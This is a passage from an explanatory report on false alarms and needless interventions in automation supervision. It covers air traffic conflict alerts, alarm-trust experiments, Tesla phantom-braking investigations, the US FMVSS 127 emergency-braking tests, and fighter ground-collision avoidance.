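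Designers can keep people involved without relying on emergencies. One of the other pilots in the Georgia Tech study suggested new search patterns for the participant to accept or reject. At the higher difficulty, participants had better awareness with this pilot than with the other three. They may also have been responsible for avoiding the ships with it, so the suggestions may not fully explain the result.

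Another proposal is adaptive automation, which varies how much the machine does as conditions change. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe it in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* as a way to keep the benefits of automation while limiting problems such as complacency. The pilot study that adjusted γ to the participant's gaze is a recent example, but gaze is a doubtful measure of awareness. In the 2024 study, people looked at the display more at the higher difficulty, yet knew less about the scene. They also looked at it about equally with Waypoint and Collision Avoidance.

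The argument is weaker against preventing only needless interventions. In the fan-out example, the supervisor still handles six real problems per robot each hour after needless interventions fall from 12 to 7. The share of interventions that are necessary rises from 33% to 46%, so the supervisor is more likely to find a real problem when checking on a robot. However, robots that look safer may also get less scrutiny when they are about to fail.

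Even a small loss of vigilance could cancel the benefit. Five fewer needless interventions save the supervisor 150 seconds per robot each hour. If the supervisor misses one more real failure in every hundred, each robot has an extra 0.06 missed failures an hour. The change is worthwhile only if a missed failure is less harmful than losing 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes, of the supervisor's time. A delivery robot stuck at a kerb might be less harmful than that, but a collision with a pedestrian would be far more harmful.

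An experiment would need to be large to detect such a change. If supervisors normally miss 2% of failures, a study needs about 3,800 real failures under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. One person supervising nine robots, each failing six times an hour, would need about 70 hours per condition.

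## False conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic control has records of many real warnings and of how people responded to them, which would be hard to get from an experiment. A large share of these warnings are false, and safety officials have long worried about a cry-wolf effect, in which false warnings teach controllers to ignore true ones. Laboratory experiments have found that false alarms do considerable harm, but the main field study of controllers found no cry-wolf effect.

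### Predicting a loss of separation

Controllers have to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, usually 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at cruising altitude. Two aircraft that are closer than both limits have lost separation. A conflict alert warns the controller before this happens. The computer projects each aircraft's path, calculates how far apart the two will be at each moment, and gives an alert if they will be too close within a set look-ahead time.

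The conflict alert in US en route centres projects each aircraft's path two to three minutes ahead using only its current speed and heading, as Rein, Masalonis and colleagues explain in *Separation Management* (2012). It still used this kind of simple projection in 2025, according to the *Signal Design Handbook* by Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025). A separate tool, the Conflict Probe, also uses flight plans and predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead.

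The alert has to come early because controllers and pilots need time to respond. The controller must notice it, read the aircraft's altitudes, choose an instruction and radio it to a pilot, who then has to acknowledge it and turn or climb. This takes at least 20 seconds and probably longer, according to an estimate in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An alert that gives less notice than that may be useless even if it is correct.

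But the further ahead the computer projects, the more likely it is that an aircraft will leave its projected path. Suppose two airliners are flying straight toward each other, each at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. With a two-minute look-ahead, the alert comes when they are 37 miles apart. Twelve seconds later, one of them makes a planned turn of 20 degrees, and they pass 5.9 miles apart. The alert was false, because they would have stayed far enough apart without it. With a one-minute look-ahead, the turn would have shown up on radar before the aircraft were close enough to trigger an alert. In a real conflict, though, the controller would have had half as long to act.

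### Why most alerts can be false

Even a very accurate detector can give mostly false alerts if the event it detects is rare. Suppose a computer checks 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 would lose separation if nobody acted. It alerts for 99% of the real conflicts and 1% of the 9,990 safe pairs. That makes 9.9 true alerts and 99.9 false ones, so 91% of the alerts are false.

In general, if *p* is the proportion of pairs in real conflict, *h* the proportion of conflicts that trigger an alert and *f* the proportion of safe pairs that do, then

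share of alerts that are true = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

An engineer can reduce *f* by requiring stronger evidence before the computer gives an alert, but this also reduces *h*. The standard model of signal detection assumes that the evidence follows a normal distribution for safe pairs and another, with a higher mean, for conflicts. Under that model, a threshold strict enough to cut the false alerts tenfold has the following effect:

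| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Missed conflicts | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| False alerts | 99.9 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 91% | 52% |

About half of the alerts are still false, and the computer now misses six times as many conflicts. Since a missed conflict can end in a collision, designers accept many false alerts to avoid a single miss.

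They can also raise the share of alerts that are true by warning of a more common event, such as a loss of separation rather than a collision. If one in a hundred losses of separation would lead to a collision, a collision detector with the original error rates would give about 1,000 false alerts for every true one.

The detector in the example correctly classifies 99% of all pairs, but almost all of these are safe pairs that it correctly ignored. Excluding those pairs, it is right only 9% of the time. Rein and colleagues had the same problem when they assessed the Conflict Probe. It looked accurate enough to help controllers when the assessment included a large set of correctly ignored pairs, but not when it included none.

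### How controllers respond

Accidents gave the FAA reason to worry about ignored alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe 11 investigations between 2002 and 2006 in which the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that controllers had either missed a conflict or low-altitude alert or not responded to it properly. In an earlier case, someone had muffled the loudspeaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. These cases don't show whether controllers respond worse where false alerts are more common.

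In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) investigated whether controllers learn from false alerts to ignore true ones. If so, controllers at facilities with more false alerts should more often respond late or not at all. The group's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), describes radar data on 497 alerts from five facilities. For each alert, the researchers recorded whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long the controller took to respond and whether the aircraft lost separation.

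Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not have more missing responses to true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers had often responded before the alert came.

The comparison covers only five facilities, so a correlation between their average rates would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, and a moderate effect could go unnoticed. Differences between facilities, such as how busy they are, could also hide an effect. In addition, radar shows only changes of path, but controllers often respond by telling pilots about nearby traffic. Allendoerfer and colleagues, who had voice recordings, found that among aircraft that received any response to a conflict alert, over 90% received such an advisory, but only about a third received an instruction to manoeuvre.

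The recordings covered 607 conflict alerts at 22 facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts en route and 44% of those near airports. In 67% of the cases where they did respond, they acted before the alert. The researchers estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary, including nuisance alerts, which are correct by the system's own rule but not needed by the controller. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), a later paper by the same researchers, gave estimates of 62% and 44%, the same as the shares of alerts that received no response. The 81–87% range seems to also include alerts that came after the controller had already acted.

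None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample led to an operational error, in which a controller lets aircraft get too close. This suggests that such errors are rare on ordinary days, but the sample is too small to rule out a rate as high as 1 in 500 alerts. Controllers could therefore handle nearly every alert well and still occasionally miss one that matters, as the accident investigations suggest.

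No one appears to have repeated the comparison across facilities, but *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined a far worse alert system. Of the 315 conflict alerts it analysed, from 11 months in West African airspace, only two were true. In 82% of cases, the system had treated two position signals from one aircraft as two aircraft, or compared false positions that matched no aircraft.

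There were no incidents, but the study had only two true alerts, too few to show whether controllers had become slower to respond to them. In a survey of 26 controllers, 73% said the false alerts increased their workload and 38% said they reduced their awareness of the situation. Most said they looked into each alert before acknowledging it, but 27% said they simply suppressed the alerts. This suggests that at least some controllers stop paying attention to alerts when nearly all of them are false.

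### Compliance and reliance in the laboratory

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared the harm from false alarms with the harm from misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while also watching a gauge, and pressed a key whenever the gauge went outside its safe range. The researchers made the gauge hard to read. After practising, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them.

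One group had no automated aid. The others had one that gave a spoken warning when it detected a failure. The aid was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and each of the two imperfect aids was right in 60% of trials. In the group with false alarms, 44% of the warnings were false, close to the rate in the field study.

| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Response time after a true alarm | Sensitivity (d′) |
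|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s (same failures, no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were significantly worse at telling real failures from normal readings (sensitivity, or d′) than those with the miss-prone aid, and worse than those with no aid.

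False alarms reduced compliance, or acting when the system warns. Students with the perfect aid responded in 0.41 seconds, which left little time to read a difficult gauge, so they probably pressed the key without checking. Those who had false alarms took four times as long, which suggests that they checked first. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they weren't ignoring them, but despite the extra time they also agreed with 35% of the false ones.

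Misses had no such effect on compliance. The miss-prone aid never gave a false alarm, so students acted on its warnings immediately. But it missed 32 of 40 failures, so they had good reason not to rely on it when it gave no warning. They watched the gauge themselves and failed to detect only 5% of the failures the aid missed. Watching the gauge took attention away from the joystick task, where their average error was 182, compared with 98 to 131 for the groups with a perfect aid or none.

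The surprising result is that false alarms reduced reliance as well. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its silence was completely trustworthy, and students could have ignored the gauge until they heard a warning. Yet their average joystick error was 243. Even in trials where the gauge stayed in range and the aid stayed silent, they did significantly worse than students with the perfect aid. (The difference in joystick error between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant.)

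Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. False alarms are conspicuous, while a person may never notice a miss, so false alarms may make the whole aid seem unreliable. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes an experiment that gives this some support. In it, false alarms and misses damaged trust about equally when both occurred on easy cases.

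The harm may also have come from the number of alarms. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, while the perfect aid sounded in only 40. The more frequent alarms interrupted the students more and gave them good reason to look at the gauge before an alarm sounded, even if they fully trusted that no alarm meant no problem. Giving every group the same number of alarms would help to separate these explanations.

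Other experiments found different patterns. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic displays, student pilots complied less as false alerts became more common, but did better on their other task. A 2017 study by Chancey and colleagues, described by Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, found that false alarms were not always worse than misses.

*Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* (2022), the most relevant recent meta-analysis, combined 68 data points from eight publications. It measured how often people followed an aid "blindly", without checking the underlying information. They did so more often when more of its alarms were true and when the absence of an alarm more reliably meant there was no problem. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, reports slopes of 0.74 for compliance and 0.89 for reliance.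 If blind compliance and the share of true alarms are both expressed as proportions, blind compliance falls by about 30 percentage points when the share of true alarms falls from 90% to 50%.

Schuler also found that people check more as an aid gets worse, so a fall in blind compliance can mean that they are checking alarms rather than ignoring them. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 participants adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence separately. This result fits the idea that compliance and reliance are independent better than Dixon and colleagues' results do.

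### Trust after a false alarm

A single false alarm often has little immediate effect on trust. *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019) measured people's trust during simulated drives, including in the ten seconds after each false alarm. Trust fell after 38 of 151 false alarms (25.2%) and rose after 28 (18.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. At least 56% of the false alarms produced no change in that time. An alarm that failed to sound did more damage to trust.

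The study measured immediate changes, not recovery over days or weeks. *In Automation We Trust* (2020) cites research showing that trust falls more after a wrong recommendation than it rises after a correct one. If each false alert lowered trust by two points and each true one raised it by one, trust would hold steady only if two thirds of alerts were true. In the field study, 53% were true, so trust would fall by 41 points over 100 alerts. This asymmetry suggests that lost trust is hard to rebuild, as does the experiment described by Lee and See, in which trust did not fully recover after the automation improved.

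Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe experiments in which errors in one of eight signals quickly made people lose trust in the other seven, although those remained perfectly reliable. A controller who stops trusting conflict alerts might therefore take other warnings less seriously.

But lower trust doesn't necessarily make controllers respond worse to conflict alerts. They may have a low opinion of the alerts and still check every one. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), an experiment on automated advice, differences in trust accounted for only about 20% of the variation in compliance.

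### Why the field and laboratory results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measured different things. False alarms slowed the students by 1.3 seconds. The field study would have had difficulty detecting a delay that small, because en route radar updates an aircraft's position only every 12 seconds. Such a delay would also rarely matter to a controller with two minutes' notice. Allendoerfer and colleagues found that when controllers first acted after a conflict alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for a traffic advisory and 88 seconds for most instructions to manoeuvre. The controllers were evidently waiting to see how the situation developed.

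The field study also did not measure whether false alerts harmed controllers' performance on other tasks, as they did for the students. Controllers in West Africa reported increased workload, which suggests that false alerts can cause problems even if nobody ignores a true one.

Any real difference that remains between the controllers and the students may be due to the controllers' expertise. Controllers constantly scan the traffic and often act before an alert, so they don't depend on alerts to find conflicts. An alert may only confirm a judgement they have already made. The students, by contrast, had to work out a reading from a confusing gauge while steering with a joystick.

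Many false alerts are also easy to understand. Two aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways may briefly point toward each other, and the computer predicts a collision because it doesn't account for the turns. An alert may also come after the controller has told a pilot to turn but before the turn shows up on radar. Controllers who know why these alerts occur have no reason to discount an alert in a different situation. The students' false alarms came at random, so they had no pattern to help them tell a true alarm from a false one.

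Finally, a controller has far more to lose by ignoring a true alert than a student had by missing a failure. The student saw the screen flash red and perhaps earned a smaller bonus. If ignoring a true alert is 1,000 times as bad as checking a false one, checking is worthwhile as long as more than about one alert in 1,000 is true. Even the West African system exceeds that rate, with two true alerts in 315.

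Expertise and high stakes don't always protect people from alarm fatigue. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite hospital research in which staff faced so many alarms that they no longer responded to every one and sometimes missed critical ones. Alarm frequency may be one difference between these hospitals and the West African system. Alarms in operating rooms can sound every four and a half minutes, while the West African system produced about one false conflict alert a day.

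No experiment has separated these explanations. One could do so by giving trained controllers the same false alerts in a simulator, with and without a clear view of the traffic. If seeing the traffic protects them, their responses to true alerts should slow only when the view is poor.

The share of false alerts may also be a poor guide to how well people perform with a warning system. Rein and colleagues' meta-analysis of 12 studies found no reliable relationship between the share of alerts that were true and how much automation helped. Overall accuracy did matter. Automation tended to help when it was right more than about 65% of the time, although the 95% interval for that threshold was 39% to 72%.

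### From false alerts to needless interventions

The base-rate arithmetic applies to people as well as computers. Suppose a supervisor recognises 99% of real failures and wrongly suspects 1% of safe situations. If one situation in 1,000 is a real failure, 91% of their interventions will be supervisory false positives. A high share of needless interventions is therefore not evidence of poor judgement. The share will tend to rise as machines become more reliable, unless supervisors become more reluctant to intervene.

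In the Berkeley experiment, supervisors intervened needlessly because they couldn't tell in time whether a robot had detected an obstacle. Base rates do not explain these false positives. The robots failed to detect 20% of obstacles, so with the same 99% and 1% rates, only 4% of interventions would have been needless.

A supervisor who waits for clearer evidence will make fewer false positives but leave less time for a rescue, just as a shorter look-ahead reduces false conflict alerts but leaves less time to respond. Controllers face the same trade-off when they act before an alert. Some of those early instructions may have been unnecessary, but Allendoerfer and colleagues could not tell how many because they didn't know what would have happened without those instructions.

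The cry-wolf effect describes how people respond to a machine's mistakes, which they can often recognise. When a supervisor intervenes needlessly, the mistake is their own, and they may well believe they prevented an accident. The experiments on false alarms therefore give no direct reason to expect that preventing needless interventions will increase trust.

The field study also doesn't show that supervisors of robots would cope equally well with false alarms. Controllers can check an alert against the aircraft positions on their screen, but a supervisor who can't see what a robot has detected can't check its alarms this way, and in that respect is more like the students with the confusing gauge.

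## False activations of automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when it predicts a crash, without waiting for the driver. The driver therefore can't check the prediction first, whereas an air traffic controller who doubts a conflict alert can check the screen before acting. A false activation slows the car even if the driver ignores it, and someone following too closely may run into it.

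### How the car decides to brake

The software repeats the same steps many times a second. It picks out objects in the signals from a radar, a camera or both, and estimates each object's position and speed. It then predicts the car's own path and discards the objects outside it. For each remaining object it calculates the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed:

TTC = d / (v_car − v_object)

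The car warns the driver when the time to collision falls below one threshold and brakes when it falls below a second, shorter one.

The second threshold has to depend on speed. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking with deceleration *a* needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop for a stationary object, so it must start braking by the time the time to collision falls to v/(2a). The driver could also steer around the object. Moving 2 m sideways with a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed.

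| Speed | Last moment to avoid the object by braking at 8 m/s² | Last moment to avoid it by steering |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.5 s | 0.9 s |
| 50 km/h | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
| 80 km/h | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |

Above about 50 km/h, automatic emergency braking can't stop the car in time if it waits until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle. It has to brake earlier, so it will sometimes brake when the driver was about to change lanes. This braking is more like a nuisance alert than a false alarm.

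The designer must also choose how much evidence the software needs that an object is real. Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle, with just enough distance left to stop. The camera takes ten pictures a second, and the software detects the stopped vehicle in every one. It also mistakes a dark shadow for a vehicle in 20% of pictures. Requiring several detections in a row filters out most shadows, but each extra picture delays braking by a tenth of a second.

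| Detections needed in a row | False activations per 10,000 shadows | Speed at impact with the stopped vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 21 km/h |
| 3 | 80 | 37 km/h |
| 5 | 3 | 48 km/h |

When a camera's software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle in one image, it is likely to make the same mistake in the next. Waiting for another image before braking therefore prevents fewer false activations than it would if the errors were independent, but loses the same braking distance. This makes it harder to decide whether to wait.

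*Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* (Jones, 2007) describes a similar trade-off for warnings, between time to respond and unnecessary alerts. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) cites a road test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning system. The system gave about one warning per 100 miles, and 45% of the warnings were false. Such rates are unsurprising when real emergencies are rare, as they also are in air traffic control. A driver may tolerate a false beep every 200 miles or so but is unlikely to tolerate false emergency braking that often, so designers require stronger evidence for braking than for a warning.

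### Phantom braking

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car brakes hard for no reason they can see. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating it in Tesla cars on 16 February 2022. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2022), the notice that opened the investigation, covers an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA had received 354 complaints about them in nine months. Inquirer's *US probes 416,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected brake activation* includes one owner's account of a drop from 80 to 69 mph in less than a second, a deceleration of at least 0.5 g (half the acceleration due to gravity). Owners also said that Tesla had told them the braking was normal.

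Complaints had risen to 758 by 4 May 2022, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla to request data. The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. Its closing report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2026), covers 695,000 cars and counts 1,182 complaints to the agency. Adding Tesla's own records and removing duplicates brings the total to about 25,900 incidents, or roughly one for every 27 cars, none of which involved a crash.

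In a typical complaint, the car lost 10–20 mph over one to three seconds on a fast road, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop or leave their lanes.

Despite the resemblance, these incidents were not AEB activations. NHTSA calls the alleged defect "separate and distinct" from AEB because it occurred only with adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving engaged. AEB monitors the road even when those features are off, and gives visible and audible warnings when it intervenes. The case shows what false activations are like for drivers, but its numbers can't be used to estimate how often AEB brakes unnecessarily.

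Some of Tesla's data fitted the timing of a design change in mid-2021, when the company switched from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. NHTSA did not conclude that this change caused the braking, but it could have, because a second sensor can prevent false activations. If a shadow causes a false detection by the camera one time in 100, and an unrelated reflection causes one by the radar one time in 100, both will be wrong together only one time in 10,000. However, a car that brakes only when both sensors agree also misses more real obstacles. If each sensor detects 99% of them, the car misses about 2% instead of 1%.

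There were no crashes because the cars lost too little speed to close the gap to the vehicle behind. Suppose a car at 70 mph suddenly loses 15 mph, and the driver behind brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later. The gap between them shrinks by 10 m. A driver following two seconds behind starts with 63 m and still has 53 m left. Even a driver half a second behind avoids a collision, though by less than 6 m. NHTSA likewise found no significant loss of distance to following vehicles and judged the demonstrated hazard to be low.

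However, 25,900 incidents without a crash are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a crash rate of up to about one in 8,600 incidents. The agency also states that closing the case is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

Complaints are a poor measure of how often the cars braked falsely, because publicity affects them. NHTSA observed that they rose around events such as a Tesla recall and the opening of the investigation. They more than doubled in the eleven weeks after the investigation opened, even though Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to address the problem. Reports later fell to 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but some owners may have stopped reporting the problem or using cruise control.

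NHTSA has also investigated false activations of AEB itself, in about 250,000 trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. According to Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles*, there were only 18 complaints, about one-twelfth of the Tesla rate when that case opened. But some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane. If a vehicle stops from 70 mph, a following driver who reacts 1.5 seconds later and brakes equally hard loses 47 m of the gap instead of 10 m. Counting false activations without considering their severity can therefore be misleading.

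### Alarms that drivers can explain

Lees and Lee tested whether it matters if a driver can tell what set off an unneeded alarm. They divided 64 people into four groups and put them in a driving simulator for about 27 minutes. One group had no collision warning system, and another had a system that warned only of the drive's five real dangers.

The other two groups had the same five warnings plus 12 unneeded ones, so only 29% of their warnings were correct. In one group, the extra warnings accompanied harmless events on the road, such as a parking car straightening up or an oversized vehicle briefly drifting into the lane. Drivers could see what had set off these nuisance alerts, which Lees and Lee call unnecessary alarms. In the other group, the extra warnings came 100 m before or after the same events, so they seemed random.

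| | Accurate system | Nuisance alerts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms during the drive | 5 | 17 | 17 |
| How often drivers braked after an unneeded alarm | – | 82% | 35% |
| Average loss of speed after an unneeded alarm | – | 3.35 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Drivers trusted the system with false alarms significantly less than either of the others. Nuisance alerts did no such harm, although just as many of those alarms were unneeded. (The gap between 3.8 and 3.3 may well be chance.)

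Traffic explains some of the difference in braking, because a vehicle that edges into the lane makes people brake with or without an alarm. But drivers who received nuisance alerts braked at these events more often than the three groups that were not warned of them.

The effects carried over to real dangers. When a danger developed gradually, drivers who had received nuisance alerts braked more often than any other group. Those who had received false alarms slowed less than drivers with the accurate system and were more likely to swerve, much like drivers with no system. Lees and Lee think the false-alarm group waited to check the danger for themselves, which left them too little room to brake.

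The results do not all favour the same system. In the last event, when a parked car suddenly pulled out, the four groups responded alike. Among drivers who also had to search for phrases on a touchscreen, even those whose system gave false alarms had a faster first reaction than those with no system. Among drivers without that distraction, those with the accurate system reacted more slowly than those with none, perhaps because they had started to wait for the alarm.

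*Imperfect vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers* gives further evidence that accurate warnings can encourage over-reliance. In that simulator study, 43 distracted drivers responded to alarms from a less reliable system by leaving more room to the vehicle ahead, while more reliable systems led them to follow more closely.

Lees and Lee recommend that designers put more effort into eliminating false alarms than nuisance alerts. The evidence is suggestive, since each group had only 16 drivers and the alarms came roughly a hundred times as often as in the road test. Drivers who find nuisance alerts helpful for half an hour may find them irritating after six months. The experiment also couldn't show whether nuisance alerts made drivers better at recognising danger or only quicker to brake at anything. If they only made drivers quicker to brake, there would be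 more unnecessary braking on real roads.

The participants also received only warnings, which they could ignore. With AEB, the car has already braked by the time the driver forms an opinion, so compliance is barely relevant. A loss of trust would appear in other behavior, such as overriding the braking or trying to turn the system off.

### Braking that is right but looks wrong

Lees and Lee classify alarms by whether the designer intended them in that situation, whether the driver can tell why they occurred, and whether they help the driver avoid a danger. One of the eight resulting types is the "incomprehensible" alarm, which is intended and useful but makes no sense to the driver. Automatic emergency braking can produce this type when, for instance, the car's radar detects hard braking two vehicles ahead while the driver sees only the van in front, still moving at full speed.

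When a car brakes for a real danger that the driver hasn't noticed, the driver can't tell this from phantom braking. If the braking works, the driver never learns that there was a danger. The driver then blames the car for an intervention that prevented a crash, which is the reverse of the overcautious supervisor's mistake.

The drivers in the Tesla complaints responded sensibly when they pressed the accelerator, because nothing was in their way. But if 99 of every 100 unexplained brakings are phantom ones, drivers will learn to respond by pressing the accelerator, and some will also do it when something is in their way. That override is an unusually dangerous supervisory false positive, because it cancels braking that the car needs.

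The experiment suggests that showing drivers what the car has detected would help. Drivers who could see what had set off the alarms kept their trust in a system that was wrong 71% of the time. A display could likewise show drivers a hidden danger, perhaps by marking the vehicle two places ahead in red. However, Lees and Lee did not test incomprehensible alarms, and a driver has little time to read a display during emergency braking. An explanation a few seconds afterward might protect trust, but it would come too late to prevent an override.

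Adding more complicated rules to reduce false alarms may make the remaining ones harder to explain. Lees and Lee warn that a more complex system could therefore undermine trust and compliance, even though it gives fewer false alarms.

### The US test for false activations

In 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which will require AEB on new cars and light trucks. The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, limits both missed and false activations. In tests, a car must avoid touching a stopped vehicle at up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. It must also pass tests in two situations that might provoke a false activation.

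In the first test, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews use to cover trenches. The plate measures 2.4 by 3.7 m and is 25 mm thick. It is harmless but reflects radar strongly. In the second test, the car drives between two stationary dummy vehicles 4.5 m apart, which tests whether the software can distinguish objects beside the car's path from objects in it.

Each test takes place in daylight at 80 km/h, both with and without driver braking. In the version with braking, the driver releases the accelerator at a time to collision of 2.1 seconds, 47 m from the plate or the gap, and presses the brake at 1.1 seconds, 24 m away. The pedal pressure alone is enough to produce 0.4 g of deceleration. This version can reveal a system that treats a driver's ordinary braking as confirmation of an emergency and adds full force.

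The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the deceleration that the driver's braking would produce. A car can therefore brake for the steel plate at just under 0.25 g, losing almost 5.5 mph every second, and still pass. A steady loss of 15 mph over two seconds, near the middle of the range in the Tesla complaints, is 0.34 g and would fail, but a loss of 10 mph over three seconds is 0.15 g and would pass.

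The limit applies only to braking, so a car can sound a false warning at the plate without failing the test. The procedure specifies what the test driver should do with the accelerator if that happens. This is a considerable gap, given how false alarms affected trust in Lees and Lee's experiment.

The tests also leave out many likely causes of false activations. They take place on a dry, even surface with no bridge or sign overhead, and the car is not allowed to drive toward or away from a low sun. Neither setup reproduces the shadows that drivers mentioned to NHTSA. A few runs are also likely to reveal only frequent faults. Even 100 runs over the plate without a false activation would show, with 95% confidence, only that the car brakes wrongly at fewer than about 3% of such plates.

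As alternatives to the tests, the final rule discusses having manufacturers document their development process and having cars store data, but the standard's false-activation requirement includes neither. Stored data would have shown how often cars brake unnecessarily on real roads, which track tests can't show.

The eCFR text bars manufacturers from providing a control that puts AEB in a mode that no longer meets the standard, with exceptions for police vehicles, towing, low-range four-wheel drive and other systems that interfere with AEB. In nearly all cases the system must return to its compliant default whenever the driver restarts the car. This keeps the protection in place for people who would have turned it off after one bad experience. Because drivers who no longer trust the system can't opt out, it is more important that false activations are rare.

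*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) quotes the president of the carmakers' trade association, who said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The association sued in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. The objection has some basis. To avoid contact at 80 km/h, a car must start braking about half a second before the driver's last chance to steer around the obstacle, and some drivers will have been planning to steer.

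NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. It is hard to say how much false activations would reduce this benefit, because even a low rate adds up across a whole country. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year. If cars braked falsely once every 100,000 miles, there would be 30 million false activations a year. At one crash per 8,600 false activations, the highest rate compatible with the Tesla record, they would cause about 3,500 crashes a year, most of them probably minor. The real number could be close to zero.

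The standard is due to apply to most manufacturers from 1 September 2029. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended it that November, clarifying the requirements for warning signals and correcting an error in a pedestrian test. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the 2029 date to 1 September 2031. The legal date remains 2029 until the agency adopts the proposal, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests that the change is final.

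NHTSA proposed the delay mainly because the systems still miss dangers. In preliminary tests, cars from model year 2025 had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that called the extension an "unnecessary delay" that endangers road users. Manufacturers could use the extra two years to improve their sensors, which is the only way to reduce missed dangers and false activations at the same time. They could also meet the contact tests by making the cars brake more readily, but this would cause more false activations. The agency has asked the public for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, with comments due within 60 days of the proposal's official publication.

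## Automatic overrides in fighter aircraft and assisted racing

Drivers can't permanently turn off automatic emergency braking under the new US standard, but fighter pilots can turn off the system that keeps them from hitting the ground. Its designers therefore had to make sure it almost never took over needlessly. They measured how late pilots were willing to pull up and set the system to act even later. A 2025 filter for simulated racing instead makes small corrections that begin slightly before the last moment. Both systems supervise a person, so a needless intervention is an error by the system.

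### Predicting a crash into the ground

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness during a hard turn. According to Air Force Magazine, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Engineers added six warning systems to the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. A warning can't save an unconscious pilot, and conscious pilots often ignored or switched off systems that warned them too early. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog et al., 1998) also identified excessive nuisance warnings as the technology's main limitation.

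The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which the Air Force began installing in F-16s in September 2014, flies the recovery itself. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes how it works:

1. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map.
2. The software simulates a recovery, which consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times normal gravity) and a climb.
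3. It scans the map ahead and records the highest ground at each distance.
4. It compares the simulated path with this profile, allowing for errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the simulation.
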